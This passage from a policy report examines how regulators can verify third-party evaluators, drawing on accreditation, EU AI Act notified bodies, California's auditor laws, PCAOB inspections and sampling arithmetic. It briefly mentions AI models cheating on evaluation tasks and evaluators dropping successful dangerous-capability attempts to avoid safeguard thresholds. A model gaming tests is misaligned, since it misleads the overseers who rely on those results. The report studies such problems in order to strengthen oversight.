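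Unannounced visits would reduce this problem, but the client has to let the assessor in, which is harder to arrange at an AI developer than at a factory. METR works inside Anthropic on negotiated terms, and an assessor watching METR would presumably need similar permission. The evaluator's work also lasts longer than an audit of a company's procedures, which may take a few days. An assessor can follow much of such an audit, but on a short visit to an evaluator stationed inside a developer, the assessor would see only a few of the judgements the evaluator makes over many months.

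### Peer evaluation

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another because an assessor can make the same mistake as the evaluator under observation, and because accreditation bodies can be stricter in some countries than in others. In the EU, Regulation 765/2008 allows each member state one national accreditation body and requires it to undergo peer evaluation. The European co-operation for Accreditation, an association of the national bodies, organises these evaluations. International associations run similar schemes elsewhere.

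A team of peer evaluators from other countries' accreditation bodies reads the procedures of the body under review, visits its offices and observes some of its assessments. During these assessments, the body's assessor may be watching an auditor question a client. Peer evaluations take place about every four years. A body that passes gains recognition for its certificates abroad, and within the EU national authorities must treat its accreditations as equivalent to those of other bodies that have passed.

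Peer evaluators mainly check whether the accreditation body applies ISO/IEC 17011 properly. They might discover that assessors in one country never ask auditors how they set pass marks, while assessors in another always do, which would explain why readings go unnoticed in the first country. But peer evaluators do not collect verdicts from auditors in both countries and compare them, so a German and a Spanish auditor could both hold valid accreditations from bodies that had passed peer evaluation and still disagree about Larkfield.

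Every accreditation body that reviews another will itself be reviewed by its peers, and all of them benefit when governments trust the mutual recognition system. This gives them a reason to keep out weak members, whose certificates would damage everyone's reputation, but also a reason to settle problems quietly. Peer evaluators mostly come from the same profession, so if accreditation bodies generally leave pass marks to the auditor's discretion, a visiting team will probably see nothing wrong with it.

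### Certifiers of AI management systems

Accreditation already covers one kind of AI evaluation. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work with AI. Certifiers audit companies against this standard and issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for those certifiers that add to the general rules for certifiers of management systems in ISO/IEC 17021-1. An accreditation body can use both sets of requirements to decide whether to accredit a certifier for this work.

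Much of ISO/IEC 42006 concerns competence. An audit team needs to understand AI technology, its specific risks and how AI systems affect people, so experience of auditing other management systems is not enough. The standard also covers how much time a certifier should allow for an audit. The general rules protect independence, for instance by barring a certifier from consulting on a management system that it certifies. An accreditation body can check all of this from staff records, contracts and audit plans.

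These rules leave the certifier a lot to interpret, mainly because ISO/IEC 42001 leaves many decisions to the company. The company decides which risks are acceptable, chooses controls, compares them with a list in an annex, and justifies any listed there that it leaves out. The certifier has to judge whether these choices make sense, but neither standard sets a level of risk that the certifier must reject. Companies had similar freedom in the platform audits, but in ISO/IEC 42001 it is deliberate, since the same standard has to work for a hospital that buys one AI tool and for a developer of frontier models.

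The pass mark is also open to interpretation, and two auditors who meet every competence requirement in ISO/IEC 42006 could apply it differently. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a failing is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Suppose Larkfield seeks a certificate, and its management system requires every dangerous-capability test to finish before release. Auditor A would call the late test a minor failing because managers recorded it and fixed the cause, while Auditor B would call it major because the system let a model reach customers before anyone knew the result. Larkfield can get its certificate by presenting an acceptable plan to correct a minor failing, but if the failing is major, the certifier must first verify the correction.

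A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers only how a company manages its AI work, and a well-managed company can still build a dangerous model. Accreditation to issue these certificates is therefore little evidence that a certifier is fit to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund AI evaluators. It says that safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected.

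### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules for admitting evaluators, but relatively few AI systems will need one. For most high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. Certain biometric systems need a notified body if harmonised standards (European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance) do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the procedure that already applies to the product, often with a notified body designated under that product's law.

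Articles 28 to 39 govern the notified bodies. Each member state must have at least one notifying authority to assess, designate and monitor them. The state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body, which makes the accreditation cycle part of the public system.

| Stage | What the Act requires | What an authority can learn about readings |
|---|---|---|
| Application (Articles 29 and 31) | The applicant describes the assessments and types of AI system for which it claims competence. It must show independence, sound procedures and enough expert staff. | Little, unless its procedures define terms or pass marks. |
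| Objections (Article 30) | The Commission and other member states have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence. | Only what the application papers already contain. |
| Monitoring (Articles 34 and 36) | The notified body hands over its documentation on request, including documents from AI providers. The authority must investigate if it has sufficient reason to think that the body is failing. | The reasoning in individual cases, as far as the files record it. |
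| Challenge to competence (Article 37) | The Commission investigates where there is reason to doubt a body's competence. It can ask the member state to act, and can suspend or withdraw the designation itself if the state does not. | Readings so odd that they cast doubt on competence. |
| Coordination (Article 38) | The Commission ensures that notified bodies cooperate in a group, in which they take part directly or through representatives. | Differences that the bodies choose to raise. |

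Under Article 33, a notified body stays responsible for any part of an assessment that it subcontracts. Bodies from outside the EU can take part under Article 39 if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent requirements.

Article 34 matters most for checking readings, because it lets an authority ask for a file without grounds for suspicion. An authority could compare how several notified bodies set their scope and pass marks by asking for their files on similar systems, but the Act doesn't require this. Articles 28 to 39 also don't require anyone to watch an assessment, although a national accreditation body that assesses notified bodies would bring its own practice of witnessing. The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter, requiring authorities to reassess each notified body at least once a year and to observe its staff auditing manufacturers. An authority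 will therefore often have watched the evaluators of AI in medical devices at work, but it might not have watched those of stand-alone biometric systems.

The coordination group could reveal differences in how notified bodies read the Act if its members are candid. Two bodies may discover in a meeting that one requires a biometric system to work equally well for all age groups while the other accepts an average across them. Where no harmonised standard settles the point, both are interpreting the Act's requirement of an "appropriate" level of accuracy. But the bodies compete for clients, and a strict one may not want to advertise that its rivals are easier to satisfy. Article 38 also doesn't give the group power to impose one reading on its members.

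The rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but the duties that will create most of their work start later. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay gives authorities more time to examine applicants, but an authority that designates a body before these dates has no compulsory AI Act assessment to watch or read. It has to rely on the applicant's documents, on interviews and on work done under other laws.

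### California's designated verifiers

California enacted two laws on AI evaluators, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes them as creating two tiers. Under AB 1405, everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register. SB 813 offers evaluators an optional designation as an "independent verification organization". The state's Government Operations Agency runs both schemes.

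SB 813 comes closer than most admission schemes to requiring an evaluator to submit its reading of a standard in advance. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. If METR applied, for example, the agency could learn whether METR counts cheating as success or failure when it estimates a model's time horizon, a choice that greatly changed its results for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the law does not mention pass marks, so an applicant could describe its measurements in full without committing to which results it would count as unsafe.

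The agency will also need something to compare the applications with. Under earlier drafts of the bill, a state commission would have developed standards for assessing AI systems, according to the summary of the bill's versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An analysis for the California Assembly describes two levels, a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law contains neither. Instead, the agency must identify and consider standards that others have written, and convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. It must also align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, partly to make results more comparable. Two applicants might still propose quite different methods and both gain designation.

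A designated organisation reports every year to the agency and the legislature. It summarises its standards and methods and describes changes in its governance, its funding and the information in its application. The law allows redactions, for example to protect trade secrets. The agency could notice from these reports that an evaluator had replaced a hard test with an easy one. But it would not learn how the evaluator applied either test to a particular developer, because the reports need not include individual audits or their verdicts.

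The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. They have to take account of:

- failures to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest
- inadequate documentation
- lapses in cybersecurity
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence

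A misreading is not on the list, although a serious one might count as a failure to follow standards or as evidence of incompetence. Some of the listed grounds, such as misrepresenting facts in an audit report, are hard to establish without checking the evidence in the audit file. Yet SB 813 gives the agency no express power to demand that evidence. The agency might try to make consent to inspections a condition of designation, which would be easier to defend in a voluntary scheme.

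Because the scheme is voluntary, its effect depends on what developers gain from using a designated organisation. GovBuddy's text states that the law does not require developers to hire one or undergo an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the identified standards is relevant but not conclusive. According to CalMatters's summary, the first version of the bill would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified its system, unless the other side rebutted the presumption. That would have given developers a stronger reason to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier.

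### California's registry

AB 1405 requires less of evaluators seeking admission. Under the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by giving its contact details, any accreditations, the state laws under which it audits, and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It must also provide a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The law does not require officials to test an auditor's competence before issuing a registration number.

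The law does more to shape the audits themselves. An auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Its report must state the scope and results, and describe any gaps in the evidence and anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess. Disclosing these gaps would make it harder to give a confident verdict on something nobody could verify, as EY appeared to do in some of its platform audits. The report must also describe whether the client kept to its own internal safety standards. Auditors A and B disagree about whether Larkfield did, and the law sets no threshold for passing.

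The auditor gives the client the report and keeps a copy, with the supporting documents, for at least ten years. The agency has no general power to demand these files. If it receives a report that a registered auditor has broken the law, it may investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs. A confirmed violation is grounds for removal from the registry.

Under this arrangement, the agency is more likely to hear about strict readings than about lenient ones. If Auditor B failed Larkfield over the late test, Larkfield would have good reason to complain. If Auditor A passed it, neither party would want an investigation, and outsiders might never see the report. A complaint about A would most likely come from one of its own staff, and the law protects employees who report their employer. Even then, the agency would have to find a violation, and an auditor who uses independent professional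 judgement, follows a recognised standard and misreads a word has probably not committed one.

Accountants follow a partly separate route. The law treats those who comply with their profession's standards as meeting its independence rules. It also treats them as meeting its rules on what a report must contain, provided the report covers the required subject matter. If the agency finds that an accountant has violated the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. Accounting firms did most of the European platform audits examined earlier, so this exception could cover much of the market. An accountant who misread a requirement could then answer to a body used to judging accountants, while another auditor who misread it in the same way answered to one used to judging AI auditors.

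Before the bill was final, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told lawmakers that it was premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards. According to Citizen Portal, she warned that a registry without clear standards would promote inconsistent audits and distrust. Her organisation represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but the enacted text supports part of her point, since it requires auditors to name their standards but not to use the same ones. One could reply that registration has to come first, because a state can't compare auditors' work until it knows who they are.

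### Rules still to come

Much depends on rules the agency has yet to write. Under the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), it has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and procedures for designation, and until 1 December 2027 to set up the registry. Both deadlines are earlier than those in the laws. The order does not change the date of 1 January 2029, from which unregistered auditors may no longer do this work. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further professional standards and regulations, so the agency could still require auditors to explain how they set their pass marks.

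California may also replace the voluntary scheme before it has run for long. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents recommendations for the state to set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent verification during training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. The legislature would have to approve these changes.

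The state could also choose the evaluator. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the recommendations ask California to consider having officials assign evaluations, so that AI companies no longer hire their own auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. An auditor who did not depend on the client for future work would have less reason to interpret a requirement in the client's favor.

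Under the proposal, a verifier could lose its licence for insufficient independence or technical expertise, so an independent and expert verifier could keep its licence while misreading the standards. If each verifier turns the state's standards into its own test procedures, California will end up with several readings of the same requirement. Unlike under the present laws, regulators would routinely receive the verifiers' findings and could compare them without waiting for a complaint.

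## Inspecting finished evaluations from the file

Most admission checks take place before an evaluator has judged many cases. In a later file review, an inspector examines a finished evaluation's report and working papers, which are the evaluator's records of its tests, evidence and reasoning. The inspector checks whether the papers support the verdict, without rerunning the tests. By tracing how the evaluator reached the verdict, the inspector can often see how the evaluator read the standard.

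### From choosing a file to hearing the reply

Suppose a regulator inspects Auditor A, which passed Larkfield although one safety test came nine days late. The regulator should begin by choosing the files itself, since A is unlikely to volunteer its most debatable case. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms, gives them no say in which audits its inspectors pick, according to its *2026 Inspection Procedures*.

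The regulator then obtains the working papers, which it needs a right to see. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* reports that the PCAOB secured this right for audits by China-based firms only in 2022. The regulator also needs the papers as they stood when A signed the report, because anything A rewrites later reflects A's later thinking. American auditing standards therefore give a firm a short period after its report to assemble the final file. After that, the firm can add documents, with a date and a reason, but cannot remove any.

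Next, the inspector retraces A's reasoning from the requirement's wording to the verdict. One practical way is to take an awkward fact, here the nine-day delay, and check in the file who noticed it, how they interpreted it and why it did not change the conclusion.

The inspector also questions the team, because the file rarely records everything. PCAOB inspectors who suspect a deficiency discuss it with the firm and read any further documents it produces. If they still suspect one, they describe it on a comment form, and the firm can answer in writing. In A's case, the inspector might write that nothing in the file explains why a late test satisfied a promise to test before release. A could reply by pointing to a memo that the inspector overlooked, which would be easy to settle, but it would be much harder to settle an argument that A's reading of "before" is reasonable.

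An audit firm has further chances to reply once the PCAOB has drafted its inspection report. *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026), a guide by King & Spalding, a law firm that defends auditors, describes the procedure. The audit firm has 30 days to submit objections to the PCAOB's board, which can change any finding. It can then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the final version. The SEC can reject or modify a finding that is "arbitrary and capricious" or inconsistent with the law.

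### What the papers must contain

Under American auditing standards, an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit should be able to understand from the working papers what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. If the papers don't show that the team carried out a procedure, the team can't persuade an inspector just by saying that it did.

Papers can pass this test and still hide the evaluator's reading. Compare two notes that Auditor A might have written about Larkfield.

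- "Test 12 completed, result below danger threshold. Satisfactory."
- "Test 12 finished nine days after release. We take the purpose of the promise to be keeping dangerous models off the market, so a late test that finds no danger is a minor shortfall. We would have failed Larkfield if the model had scored above the threshold."

An inspector who sees only the first note may never learn of the delay. The second note gives A's criterion, its pass mark and the result that would have changed A's mind, so the inspector can quickly tell whether to disagree. Adding the date when A set the pass mark would improve the note, because a pass mark is far less convincing if A set it after seeing the result.

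Records of internal disputes are particularly valuable. American auditors must document disagreements within the team about their final conclusions on significant matters, and how they resolved them. People tend to argue where a standard is unclear, so inspectors can use these notes to find requirements that another evaluator might have read differently. But a firm that expects inspectors to use the notes against it has a reason to leave disagreements unrecorded.

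### The PCAOB: parts of selected audits

Every year the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. In 2025 it reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). It examines only parts of each audit, usually those that are complex or risky or where auditors often make mistakes. For instance, inspectors looked at revenue in 42 of EY's 64 audits, but at income taxes in only five.

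The most widely used figure from these inspections is the Part I.A deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits listed in Part I.A of the inspection report. Part I.A lists audits with deficiencies so significant that the firm, when it issued its report, "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence to support its opinion". Other parts cover lesser breaches of the standards and breaches of the independence rules.

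The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) describes, for example, a technology company that had recorded no tax liability on certain foreign earnings because it planned to keep the money invested abroad. EY did nothing to evaluate the evidence for these plans beyond asking the managers. In another audit, EY relied on schedules that the company had prepared, but did not test their accuracy. The PCAOB also found, in *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), that Deloitte's sample for some of its revenue tests was too small.

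An audit is deficient when the auditor lacked enough evidence for its verdict, but the verdict may still be correct. Inspectors see what the auditor kept and what the company published, but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. The PCAOB therefore often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents audit firms, reports that only one restatement of accounts was linked to the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025. Of those audits, 39 were deficient. Either most of the 39 companies had sound accounts, or nobody has yet found the mistakes in them.

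*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for each of the six firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the Big Four fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported a rate of 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors found faults more often in audits of brokerage firms, at 66 per cent of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

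### Why the rate does not describe all audits

The 8 per cent deficiency rate applies only to the inspected audits, which the PCAOB warns are not a representative sample. At EY, inspectors chose 48 of the 64 audits because they looked risky and 12 at random. A target team, which concentrates on particular topics, chose the other four. The inspection reports on Deloitte and EY and the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) show how much the method of selection matters. The table adds up the three firms' results.

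| Year | Deficient among audits picked for risk | Deficient among the other picks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 of 128 (30%) | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| 2024 | 38 of 144 (26%) | 2 of 47 (4%) |
| 2025 | 14 of 144 (10%) | 0 of 48 (0%) |

In 2024, the rate among audits picked for risk was about six times the rate among the others. The gap was much smaller in 2023, so no fixed correction would convert the published rate into a rate for all audits.

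The random picks are a better guide to ordinary audits, but the three firms had only 36 between them in 2025. None was deficient. If 8 per cent of the firms' audits had deficiencies that the inspectors could find, 36 random picks would still all be clean about one time in 20 (0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.05). The true rate of such deficiencies could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 8 per cent. The rate for deficiencies of any kind could be higher, because the inspectors skipped large parts of each audit.

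Deficiency rates from smaller samples can be almost meaningless. Ellis (2025), in *PCAOB inspection report*, describes how the rate at EY's Canadian firm fell from 50 to 25 per cent. The PCAOB had inspected four audits each time, so the improvement was one fewer deficient audit.

### When the inspector's own reading may have changed

The cause of the sudden fall in 2025 is uncertain. EY attributes its result to a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, and in contrast to the previous year, the PCAOB published no study explaining the improvement. The four inspection reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that some firms had persuaded the board to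 drop findings. The author admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

The same article puts the odds that chance alone produced the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000, a figure the author calculated with an AI model and then checked. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the rate fell because audits improved, inspectors became more lenient, or inspectors changed which audits they chose.

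When a regulator uses file review to check readings, its inspectors also have to decide what "sufficient" evidence means, so a deficiency rate measures auditors against the inspectors' reading at the time. The PCAOB could test whether its own reading has changed by giving current inspectors some files from 2023 without the original findings. If they found far fewer deficiencies than the original inspectors did, better auditing could not explain the difference, because the files would be the same.

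The PCAOB may soon rely less on individual files. Its new board plans to concentrate on each firm's overall system of quality control, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. This could help catch a misreading in a firm-wide manual, which would affect every client, but it would miss readings that the manual leaves to each team.

### Medical devices: a planned sample of assessments

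Article 45 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the authorities that supervise notified bodies to also review "an appropriate number" of each body's finished assessments of manufacturers' technical documentation. This documentation describes the device, its risks and the tests done on it. The authorities must pay particular attention to the clinical evaluation, the manufacturer's case that the device is safe and works in patients.

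Article 45 requires a sample that represents the types and risks of device that the notified body certifies, with particular attention to high-risk devices. The authority must justify the sample in a written plan and show the plan to the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national experts, on request. The group can recommend that authorities review more or fewer files, for example after safety problems with one kind of device. Such a sample should represent ordinary work better than the PCAOB's selection does, though the extra attention to high-risk devices will still skew any overall error rate.

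Reviewers also see more than PCAOB inspectors do. They check the notified body's procedures and conclusions against the manufacturer's documentation, so they can find evidence that the body overlooked. Suppose a company retrains software that detects tumours in scans and relies on a clinical study of the previous version. The notified body accepts the study because it judges the two versions similar enough. A reviewer can read what the body wrote about similarity, look at the manufacturer's comparison of the versions, and decide whether the study supports the certificate. The comparison might show that the new version performs differently on one type of scanner, which the notified body's papers might not mention.

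The design has two gaps. For many medium-risk devices, the notified body assesses the documentation of only a representative device from each group, so the authority samples from assessments that cover only some of the devices. The phrase "an appropriate number" is also open to interpretation, so a German authority could review many more files than a Spanish one. Outsiders would struggle to find out about such a difference because the annual reports on this monitoring are confidential apart from a public summary.

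### Cryptographic modules: every report before approval

The United States and Canada go further in their joint Cryptographic Module Validation Program. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data in a product such as a phone or a server. American federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use modules that the programme has validated. The developer hires an accredited private laboratory, which tests the module against a shared standard, currently FIPS 140-3, and submits a report. Staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the report, send the laboratory questions, and validate the module only when they are satisfied with the answers.

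Because the reviewers cover every laboratory's reports, they can notice when one laboratory accepts a kind of evidence that another rejects. They can also correct a misreading before any agency relies on it. The PCAOB, by contrast, usually finds a deficiency after investors have had the auditor's opinion for months.

Reviewing reports this way creates a long queue, and those under FIPS 140-3 have often waited more than a year for validation. Even a small shortage of reviewers causes long delays. If laboratories submit 25 reports a month and the reviewers finish 20, the backlog grows by 60 a year, and after two years a new report waits six months before anyone opens it. Developers release new versions while reports wait, so an agency may have to choose between an old module with a certificate and a newer, safer one without. The programme has tried to shorten the wait with interim validations,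 which expire sooner than ordinary ones.

| | PCAOB | Medical device authorities | Cryptographic module programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Parts of selected audits, most of them picked for risk | A planned sample of assessments | Every laboratory report |
| Timing | After the auditor's opinion | Usually after certification | Before validation |
| Material from the client | What the auditor kept and the company published | The manufacturer's technical and clinical documentation | Documents submitted with the report |
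| Published results | Deficiencies in each audit, without the client's name | A summary of monitoring | Certificates and a list of modules under review |

A year-long queue would be too slow for frontier AI models, which developers often replace within months. But there are so few frontier developers that a small team could perhaps read every evaluation report within the deadline in Gottheimer's bill, if it did not also have to check thousands of transcripts.

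### How many files are enough

A regulator that cannot read every file needs to know how many to draw. The calculation is the same as for witnessed audits. If an evaluator misreads a requirement in 10 per cent of its files, a regulator that draws *n* files at random from a large pool has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of finding at least one error, and needs 29 files for a 95 per cent chance. The table shows how these numbers change with the assumptions.

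| Situation | Chance that ten files reveal an error | Files needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of files contain the misreading | 65% | 29 |
| The same, but inspectors notice it only half the time | 40% | 59 |
| 2% of files contain the misreading | 18% | 149 |
| 10% overall, but 30% among the risky files that inspectors choose | 97% | 9 |

The second row is probably more realistic than the first, because an inspector may review the wrong part of the file or miss the error by sharing the evaluator's misreading. Regulators like to pick files for risk because, as the last row shows, nine files picked this way are as effective as 29 picked without regard to risk.

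Finding an error is much easier than measuring how common it is. If one of ten randomly chosen files contains a misreading, the rate across all files could plausibly be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent. The regulator can ask the evaluator about the misread requirement, but doesn't know enough to rank the evaluator against a competitor.

### Evaluators with two or three clients

An evaluator of frontier AI may have only two or three clients, so the regulator can read every file instead of sampling. The regulator then knows what the evaluator has done so far, but learns little about what it will do next. An evaluator that misreads the requirement for 63 per cent of clients would still make no errors with its first three about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). A single error among three clients would produce an alarming error rate of 33 per cent.

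The regulator could instead sample judgements within each file. An evaluation of one developer might involve 200 decisions about scope, evidence and scoring, and the regulator could feasibly check 29. The sampling arithmetic is less reassuring here, because the same few people made all 200 decisions with the same manual. If they misunderstood what counts as a release, the mistake could affect dozens of decisions or none of those in the sample.

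It may be more useful to take one requirement and compare how every evaluator handled it. With about five frontier developers, a regulator could read all the relevant passages side by side. It could then see, for example, that one evaluator counts internal use as release and another doesn't, without estimating anyone's error rate.

The PCAOB calls companies "Issuer A" or "Issuer B" in its reports, but in a market with only three AI developers, such labels would hardly hide which one was meant, so a regulator might also have to publish less. An evaluator stationed inside a developer may never quite finish its evaluation, so the regulator would need to set dates on which the evaluator closes its file. Otherwise, there would be no fixed record to inspect.

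### The complaint about second-guessing

Auditors object that inspectors replace reasonable judgements with their own. The law firm King & Spalding argues that inspectors may have issued overly rigid comments on individual audits instead of focusing on real threats to quality. It lists "aggressive interpretations of standards" among the grounds on which a firm can challenge a finding. King & Spalding earns money from such challenges, but the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has lent some support by saying that a fresh look at the inspection programme could help avoid unnecessary findings.

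Hindsight makes the complaint more serious. Peirce (2024), then an SEC commissioner, warned that auditors would fear being second-guessed with the benefit of hindsight. She was criticising a rule on auditors' legal liability, but the concern also applies to inspections. An inspector who knows that a company later collapsed, or that a model later helped someone attack a power station, will find it hard to read the file as the evaluator saw it at the time.

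The PCAOB partly answers this objection by defining a deficiency in terms of the evidence the firm had when it issued its opinion. Many findings also involve no delicate judgement. EY, for example, used a company's schedules without testing their accuracy, so the inspectors were not overruling a carefully weighed choice. Deloitte's small sample is a better example for the objectors, because auditing standards leave sample sizes largely to the auditor and the inspectors evidently had a different idea of what was enough.

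Inspectors must still be able to challenge such choices, because otherwise each evaluator would set its own standard. A fair inspector would treat a missing reason differently from an unconvincing one. If Auditor A's papers never mention the late test, that is a deficiency whichever reading of "before" is right. If they contain the longer note quoted earlier, an inspector who sides with Auditor B has found a disagreement about what the requirement means. Recording this as A's failure would settle the dispute in B's favour before anyone had properly decided which reading is right.

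Disputes also need a public record if other evaluators are to learn from them. The law firm King & Spalding describes an inspection report that the PCAOB reissued with a finding still blacked out, apparently because the SEC had sided with the audit firm. Other auditors cannot see which interpretation the SEC rejected. King & Spalding advises clients to ask for even the black marks to be removed, so that readers will not know there was a dispute.

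### What an AI evaluation file would have to hold

An AI evaluator's file has to preserve the test conditions, because the system's answers vary from one attempt to the next and depend heavily on those conditions. The working papers of a financial audit, by contrast, mostly concern documents that stay the same. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit procedures be traceable and, where feasible, reproducible. For a test of dangerous capabilities, an inspector would need at least the following.

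| Record | What an inspector could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts, including any standing instructions to the model | Whether the evaluator made a serious attempt to draw out the capability or asked once and accepted a refusal |
| Exact model version and settings, including which safeguards were active | Whether the evaluator tested the model that customers received |
| Tools, time limits and number of attempts | Whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because it had no internet access or ran out of time |
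| Complete transcripts, including failed attempts | Whether the model solved the task, cheated, refused or stopped because of a technical fault |
| Scoring rules, with the name or version of the grader | What the evaluator counted as success, and whether a person or another AI model applied the rule |
| Exclusions, each with a reason and a date | Whether the evaluator dropped results after it saw what they would do to the verdict |

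Excluding a few attempts can change an evaluation's verdict. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 20 per cent of attempts at a dangerous task. The model succeeds in 12 of 50 attempts, or 24 per cent. The evaluator then excludes five of the successes as lucky guesses, which leaves seven in 45, or about 16 per cent, and the model no longer needs the safeguards. An inspector who saw only the final percentage would not know about the exclusions. With the transcripts and the list of exclusions, the inspector could review the five attempts and ask why the evaluator did not also look for unlucky failures.

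The file also needs to include the reasoning that links the test to the requirement, since even perfect transcripts from METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol would not settle how to count cheating. If the evaluator states before testing what would count as a failure, as Jin and her colleagues suggest, the file should include that statement, its date, and an explanation of any later change. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions under which their findings remain valid, which would let an inspector see whether a verdict on one model version was meant to cover the next.

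If an evaluator ran 100 tasks with 20 attempts each, the file would contain 2,000 transcripts, some of which could be hundreds of pages long. An inspector could read a random sample, along with every excluded attempt and every attempt close to the pass mark. Software could search the rest for signs of cheating or technical faults, although an inspector who used the same AI grader as the evaluator would probably repeat the grader's mistakes. Some transcripts might contain instructions for making a weapon, so the inspector may have to read them at a secure site.

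Rules on keeping documents, such as those in California's AB 1405, preserve only what an evaluator recorded. The file should therefore list the tests that the evaluator considered and rejected, with its reasons. If Auditor A had decided that industrial control systems were outside the scope of Larkfield's promise, an inspector might be able to learn this only from that list.

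## Repeating evaluations and comparing the results

An inspector who reads Auditor A's file on Larkfield can learn how A reached its verdict, but not what Auditor B would have decided. To find out, a regulator can send another team to evaluate the same company or product, as researchers did in a trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India. It can also arrange a proficiency test, in which many evaluators assess the same item and an organiser compares their results. A repeat evaluation checks an evaluator's real work, while a proficiency test makes it easier to compare many evaluators at once.

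### Second surveys of American hospitals

American hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, must meet federal conditions on matters such as infection control, nursing and fire safety. A state agency or a private accreditor inspects the hospital. The largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, covered about 83 per cent of accredited hospitals in 2021. Since 1972, federal law has required the agency that runs Medicare, now called the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), to check the Joint Commission's hospital inspections. CMS must now check the other accreditors' inspections too.

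For many years CMS had state inspectors resurvey a sample of hospitals that an accreditor had already surveyed. The inspectors did a full survey within 60 days of the accreditor's, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then looked for serious deficiencies, meaning failures to meet an entire federal condition, for which the accreditor had recorded nothing comparable. The disparity rate is the share of second surveys that turned up at least one such omission. In an example from the federal regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, state inspectors do 200 second surveys and find serious deficiencies at 60 facilities. The accreditor had recorded comparable deficiencies at 22 of those 60, so the disparity rate is (60 − 22) / 200, or 19 per cent.

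The latest figures for hospitals, in CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), are several years old. CMS suspended the surveys in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and did none in fiscal year 2021.

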